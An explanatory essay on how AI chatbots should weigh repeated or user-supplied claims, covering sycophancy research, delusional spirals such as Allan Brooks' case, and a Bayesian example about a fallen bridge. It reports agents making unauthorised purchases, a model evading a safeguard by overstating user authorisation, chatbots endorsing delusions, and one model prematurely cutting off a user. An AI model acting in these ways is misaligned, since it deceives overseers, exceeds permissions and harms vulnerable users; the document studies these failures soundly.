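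OpenAI tested agents in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, giving them a policy that listed when they must get the user's approval, such as before making purchases. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests covered agents' own mistakes more than attacks, but asking the user for approval can stop both.

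Agents sometimes accept approval they cannot check. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also got around a safeguard by overstating what its user had authorised. When an agent tells a program that "the user approved this", the program should therefore look for the user's approval in a record that the agent cannot write to.

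## Long conversations in which a user builds a detailed world

A user may talk to a chatbot about one idea for weeks, pasting in notes and asking for summaries. The context can eventually hold hundreds of pages that agree with one another, even though nobody set out to deceive the model. All of those pages may be based on something the user believed on the first day.

Suppose Nora, who is researching her family, tells a model that her grandfather used to say the Kelmsworth bridge fell in 1911. The model starts out 10% confident that it did, as before, and treats such a family story as twice as likely to exist if the bridge fell. The table shows what happens to the claim after that.

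| Turn | What enters the conversation | Correct probability | If the model counts each item as new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora repeats her grandfather's story | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | The model replies that a March flood could easily crack an iron bridge's pier | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | At Nora's request, the model writes a timeline of the collapse | 18% | 47% |
| 4 | A week later, Nora uploads the timeline in a file called "research notes" | 18% | 64% |
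| 5 | The model summarises the file and remarks that testimony, engineering and research all agree | 18% | 78% |

By turn 5 the model is citing three kinds of support, all from one grandfather. The remark about floods draws on real knowledge, but the model had that knowledge before Nora wrote anything, so the initial 10% already includes it. The upload in turn 4 is probably the easiest to mistake for evidence, because it is a separate document with its own title.

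A model can trace a claim's origin more easily here than with five anonymous web pages, because the transcript records what was said in order. It can look back and find that the timeline came from its own reply. It loses this advantage if the software replaces old messages with a summary, or stores a note such as "Nora's research confirmed the collapse" for later conversations.

### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

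Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what its user believes or wants to hear. The usual explanation is that companies train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that this explanation overemphasizes approval. It proposes that a model that gives in to a user's false claim is treating the claim like any other new information in its context, but giving it too much weight.

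Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added one sentence supporting a wrong answer and varied the source it credited. Adding "I believe the answer is B" changed some answers, but crediting the same answer to a credible outside source, such as a professor or a textbook, changed far more. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer chose the outside source's answer more often than the user's.

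If models agreed mainly to please the user, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would read the answer, and the user's false belief still influenced their answers about as much as before. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would read the answer.

This is good evidence that approval is not the main cause of factual sycophancy, though the user's opinion had more influence than an unnamed friend's. The result may not extend to flattery. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same mechanism makes models overpraise a user's work, and overpraise is common in the long conversations described below.

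Their explanation also predicts that making a model less sycophantic will make it harder to correct, and they found this. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Opus 5 resists unsupported opinions much better, but it also ignores most suggestions from credible sources such as textbooks. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered both rates.

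Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy in two small open models, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

### Authorities that the user supplies

In those experiments, the professor existed only as a few words in the prompt, as did the several independent sources that agreed in another version. A user is therefore more likely to get a model to agree by writing "an archivist confirmed it" than "I think so," even if there was no archivist. The user may do this without lying, for example by half-remembering a conversation or quoting an expert the chatbot made up earlier.

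A user's report of a tool's output can have a similar effect. When a user wrote that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most of the models shifted toward that answer nearly as much as when they had called the tool themselves. But the answer came through a channel the user did not control only when the model called the tool.

To see what such a citation is worth, suppose an archivist would confirm the collapse 95% of the time if the bridge fell and 5% of the time if it did not. Suppose also that there is a probability *q* that Nora never asked one and would claim a confirmation either way. Otherwise she reports the answer honestly. The likelihood ratio of her sentence is

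$$\frac{0.95(1-q)+q}{0.05(1-q)+q}.$$

| Chance that Nora never asked an archivist | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the collapse, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 68% |
| 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

Even a modest doubt about the archivist removes most of the value of their expertise. Adding a title or a university to the sentence should not restore that value, since anyone can type them. The model can ask which record the archivist consulted and whether there is a copy it can open, without accusing Nora of anything.

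### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled what repeated agreement does to the person on the other side. Their simulated user wants to know whether some claim is true or false and starts at 50%. In their example the claim is that vaccines are safe, which is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

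1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as her current confidence suggests. At 70% confidence in a claim, she asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each fact points towards the truth with a probability of 60%.
3. The bot chooses a reply. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it says whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
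4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always reports at random.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

The user gives every reply a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She crosses the threshold once replies supporting the falsehood outnumber the others by twelve, because 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial bot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate is significantly higher even when π is 10%, and it reaches one half when π is 100%. A bot that always agrees gives her no information, but she still counts its replies as evidence, so she becomes certain of whichever side she happened to favour early on.

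At rates in between, the user's belief and the bot's support for it strengthen each other. Suppose π is 50% and the user believes the falsehood so firmly that she states it every round. The bot then supports it in 70% of its replies, although only 40% of the facts support it.

The "ideal Bayesian" of the title is ideal only in her arithmetic, because she wrongly assumes that the replies do not depend on what she has just said. She makes the same mistake as a reader who counts the memoir and the newspaper as separate evidence without knowing that one was copied from the other.

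The first of two remedies Chandra and colleagues tested was to stop the bot from inventing anything, so a sycophantic reply had to be one of the two true facts. Spirals became rarer but still increased with π. If the user voices the falsehood, the bot can support it whenever at least one of the two facts points that way, which happens 64% of the time. Everything the bot tells her is true, but the selection is biased. If she knew that the bot always selected facts this way, she would give a supporting fact a ratio of only 1.3. She would give a contrary fact a ratio of 2.25, which is higher than usual, because the bot reports one only when neither fact supports her.

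The other remedy was to warn the user. The warned user knows how a sycophantic bot behaves but has to estimate how often it does so (π) during the conversation. The warning greatly reduced spirals, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to detect and spirals became less common. With both remedies together, spirals still became more common as π rose, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot selects true statements than when it invents false ones.

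If the warned user's assumptions are right, the claims she holds with 99% confidence must be true about 99% of the time. If she starts from even odds, her chance of false certainty is therefore at most about 1%, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. So the warning removes most of the danger for a perfect reasoner, though Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small rate would affect many people when a billion use chatbots. Real users may also do much worse than the simulated one.

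### What the chat logs contain

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to label every message. In a sample of 560 labels, 77.9% matched the majority judgement of human raters, so the percentages are approximate. Distinguishing role-play from sincere statements was hardest and took many rounds of revision.

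Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their own messages, and showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% (more than 80% according to the paper's introduction). They commonly rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and then called the result important. Turn 2 of Nora's conversation follows the same pattern, but without the praise. The users studied had already come to harm, so the figures do not describe ordinary conversations.

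*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same logs to estimate how much each party's delusional messages raised the odds of further ones.

| Influence | Average effect on the odds | Turns until a message's effect halves |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on the user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
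| User on the chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The delusion persisted mostly because the chatbot stayed consistent with what it had already written. These findings are statistical associations in 19 people's logs, so they cannot prove causation. But they fit the account of a model treating its earlier endorsements as support, and they suggest that a chatbot needs to be able to retract a mistake.

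### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area with no history of mental illness, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report, he asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

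If a chatbot will reassure its user whether or not the formula works, even fifty reassurances are no evidence that it does. The user would find this hard to notice. Someone who gave each reassurance a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 would multiply the odds that the formula works by 117 after fifty of them.

Brooks wrote to people about the discovery and began to doubt it when nobody replied. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he stopped believing in it when he took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually answered that this was not possible. ChatGPT then wrote that none of it was real. Brooks, who is now in therapy, has described the episode as the most traumatic of his life.

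Chatbots tend to agree with users, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a user's idea is true. Its disagreement can be much stronger evidence against the idea, because a chatbot would rarely reject a sound idea that the user cares about.

Gemini's absence from the first conversation probably also mattered. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models a 116-turn transcript in which a chatbot and a fictional user, Lee, had convinced each other that reality is a simulation. Each model received the chatbot's side as its own earlier words. The researchers scored each model's replies to new messages from Lee on a risk scale from 0 to 3. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model than the one Brooks consulted, averaged 0.90 with no history and 2.08 with the full transcript.

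### When a long history helps

The same transcript made two of the five models safer. GPT-5.2 Instant was rather lenient when it was given only Lee's messages, often treating them as philosophy or metaphor. When it also had the history, it quoted Lee's earlier statements back to him as reasons for concern and apologised for going along with the story. Claude Opus 4.5 also intervened more with the history than without it. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate."

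The transcript contained plenty of evidence about Lee, such as how isolated he was and how fixed his ideas had become, but none that the world was a simulation. A model that separates what a long conversation shows about the user from whether the user's claims are true can learn from the conversation without adopting its conclusions.

Not every recent model manages this. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real users' conversations to newer models. All of them encouraged delusions less often than the original chatbots had, partly because the researchers had chosen the original chatbots' worst moments. But each additional 100 messages of history raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often such replies had already appeared.

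### Teaching a model which reports are new

A model that updated on a user's claim once, and not again when the claim reappeared, would avoid both sycophancy and stubbornness. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang and colleagues tried to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to do this. Their transcripts concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve is open, and label each report as either passing on an earlier observation or introducing a new one.

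The training rewards a model for keeping its answer the same when the only additions are relays, which are reports that pass on an observation it has already seen. It also rewards the model for changing its answer by the same amount after a new observation, however many relays came first.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same models on correct probabilities alone. They then fed each model eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's own previous answer. The comparison version of Qwen drifted by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, enough to move a claim's probability from 50% to 73% with no new evidence. The version trained on the two rules drifted by 0.09, enough to move it from 50% to 52%.

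A model could achieve this by ignoring everything, so they also tested the models on pairs of reports with the same author and the same stated result, where only one report described a new measurement. On a scale where 1 means the model distinguished the two exactly as much as Bayes' rule requires, Qwen's score rose from 0.03 to 0.78 and Phi's from 0.07 to 0.77.

They then simulated a feedback loop in which people repeated a model's conclusions back to it more often when it sounded confident. The new training reduced the resulting drift and errors by 65% to 91%.

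This is encouraging because the blunt instructions that Shapira and colleagues tried could not separate the two kinds of updating. But the transcripts labeled which reports were relays, and the labels were always right. Nora's "research notes" file has no such label. A chatbot would have to work out from the conversation where the notes came from, which these experiments did not test.

### What only the user knows

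Users are often the best source available, as when Nora reports what her grandfather said or a patient says where it hurts. A model that demanded documents for such things would be useless, and its doubts would usually be wrong. The model should treat the user's testimony as one evidence root, giving it full weight but counting it only once.

The model should also notice when the user adds new evidence. If Nora says in turn 6 that she has found her great-aunt's diary, which describes the wreck, the model should raise the probability again, because the great-aunt is a second observer. It should not raise it just because Nora says she is now completely convinced, unless something outside the conversation convinced her. Asking "How did you find that out?" will often show whether she has new evidence.

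Arguments also differ from reports in that the model can check their steps. If Nora offers a proof or a calculation, its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a long conversation can justifiably make the model more confident of a theorem without any new observation. Mathematical claims like Brooks's are therefore easier to settle than historical ones, provided that the model checks the work, for example by running the code on cases with known answers.

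A model can fail a user who has an unusual idea and a bad week by being too suspicious as well as by not being suspicious enough. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user whose mild odd experiences developed into psychosis. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated the situation as a possible illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and told the user to stop talking to it, which the researchers considered premature.

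### Working inside a premise

Novelists, game players and lawyers often want a model to take a premise for granted. If Nora is writing a novel in which the bridge fell, a model that mentioned its doubts about the collapse on every page would be tiresome.

Probability theory already has a way to reason from a premise without believing it. Suppose the county would very likely have hired a ferry if the bridge fell, with a probability of 90%, and otherwise probably would not have, with a probability of 5%. The model can tell Nora that in her story there should be a ferry. Its own estimate that there really was one is

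$$0.90\times 0.18+0.05\times 0.82\approx 0.20.$$

The 90% is a conditional probability, and using it does not change the 18%. The model can then invent the ferryman, his prices and a quarrel over the landing stage, and these details may fit together perfectly. But it could have invented equally coherent details if the bridge had stood, so their coherence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence that the bridge fell.

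In practice, a user who began by supposing that something was true may have come to believe it a hundred pages later. Mehta and colleagues report that some of the conversations in their logs seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into sincere belief. In Nicholls and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked. Asking once would have been enough to find out, and wouldn't have spoiled the game if the user was playing one.

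The model should also stop reasoning from the premise when a real-world decision depends on it. Gemini 3 Pro often failed to do this and argued from inside Lee's story. It advised him to keep taking his psychiatric medication, but because this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. The advice was good, but the reason confirmed the delusion and would no longer support the advice if Lee decided that the simulation worked differently.

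GPT-5.2 handled a harder request better. Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation. The model declined to present the simulation as literal truth and instead drafted a letter in which Lee told them that his thoughts had become frightening and that he needed help. The letter used what Lee had said about his own experience, which he knew firsthand, and left out the theory he had built on it.

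### Checks from outside the conversation

A check can justify more confidence in an idea only if it comes from outside the conversation and could have come out against the idea. Asking the same chatbot again in the same thread meets neither condition. Starting a fresh conversation is somewhat better, if the user describes the idea neutrally and leaves out the earlier replies. Asking a person with relevant knowledge who has not read the transcript is better still. Running an experiment is also better, if the user writes down beforehand which result would count against the idea.

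The story Nora and the model have built can suggest where to look for evidence. If the bridge fell, the county's accounts for spring 1911 should probably record the hire of a ferry. On the figures above, finding that entry has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, and would raise the probability of the collapse from 18% to 80%. Complete accounts with no ferry would lower it to about 2%. For either result to count in full, the model needs to open the accounts on the archive's own website, because a copy Nora typed into the chat would again depend on Nora.
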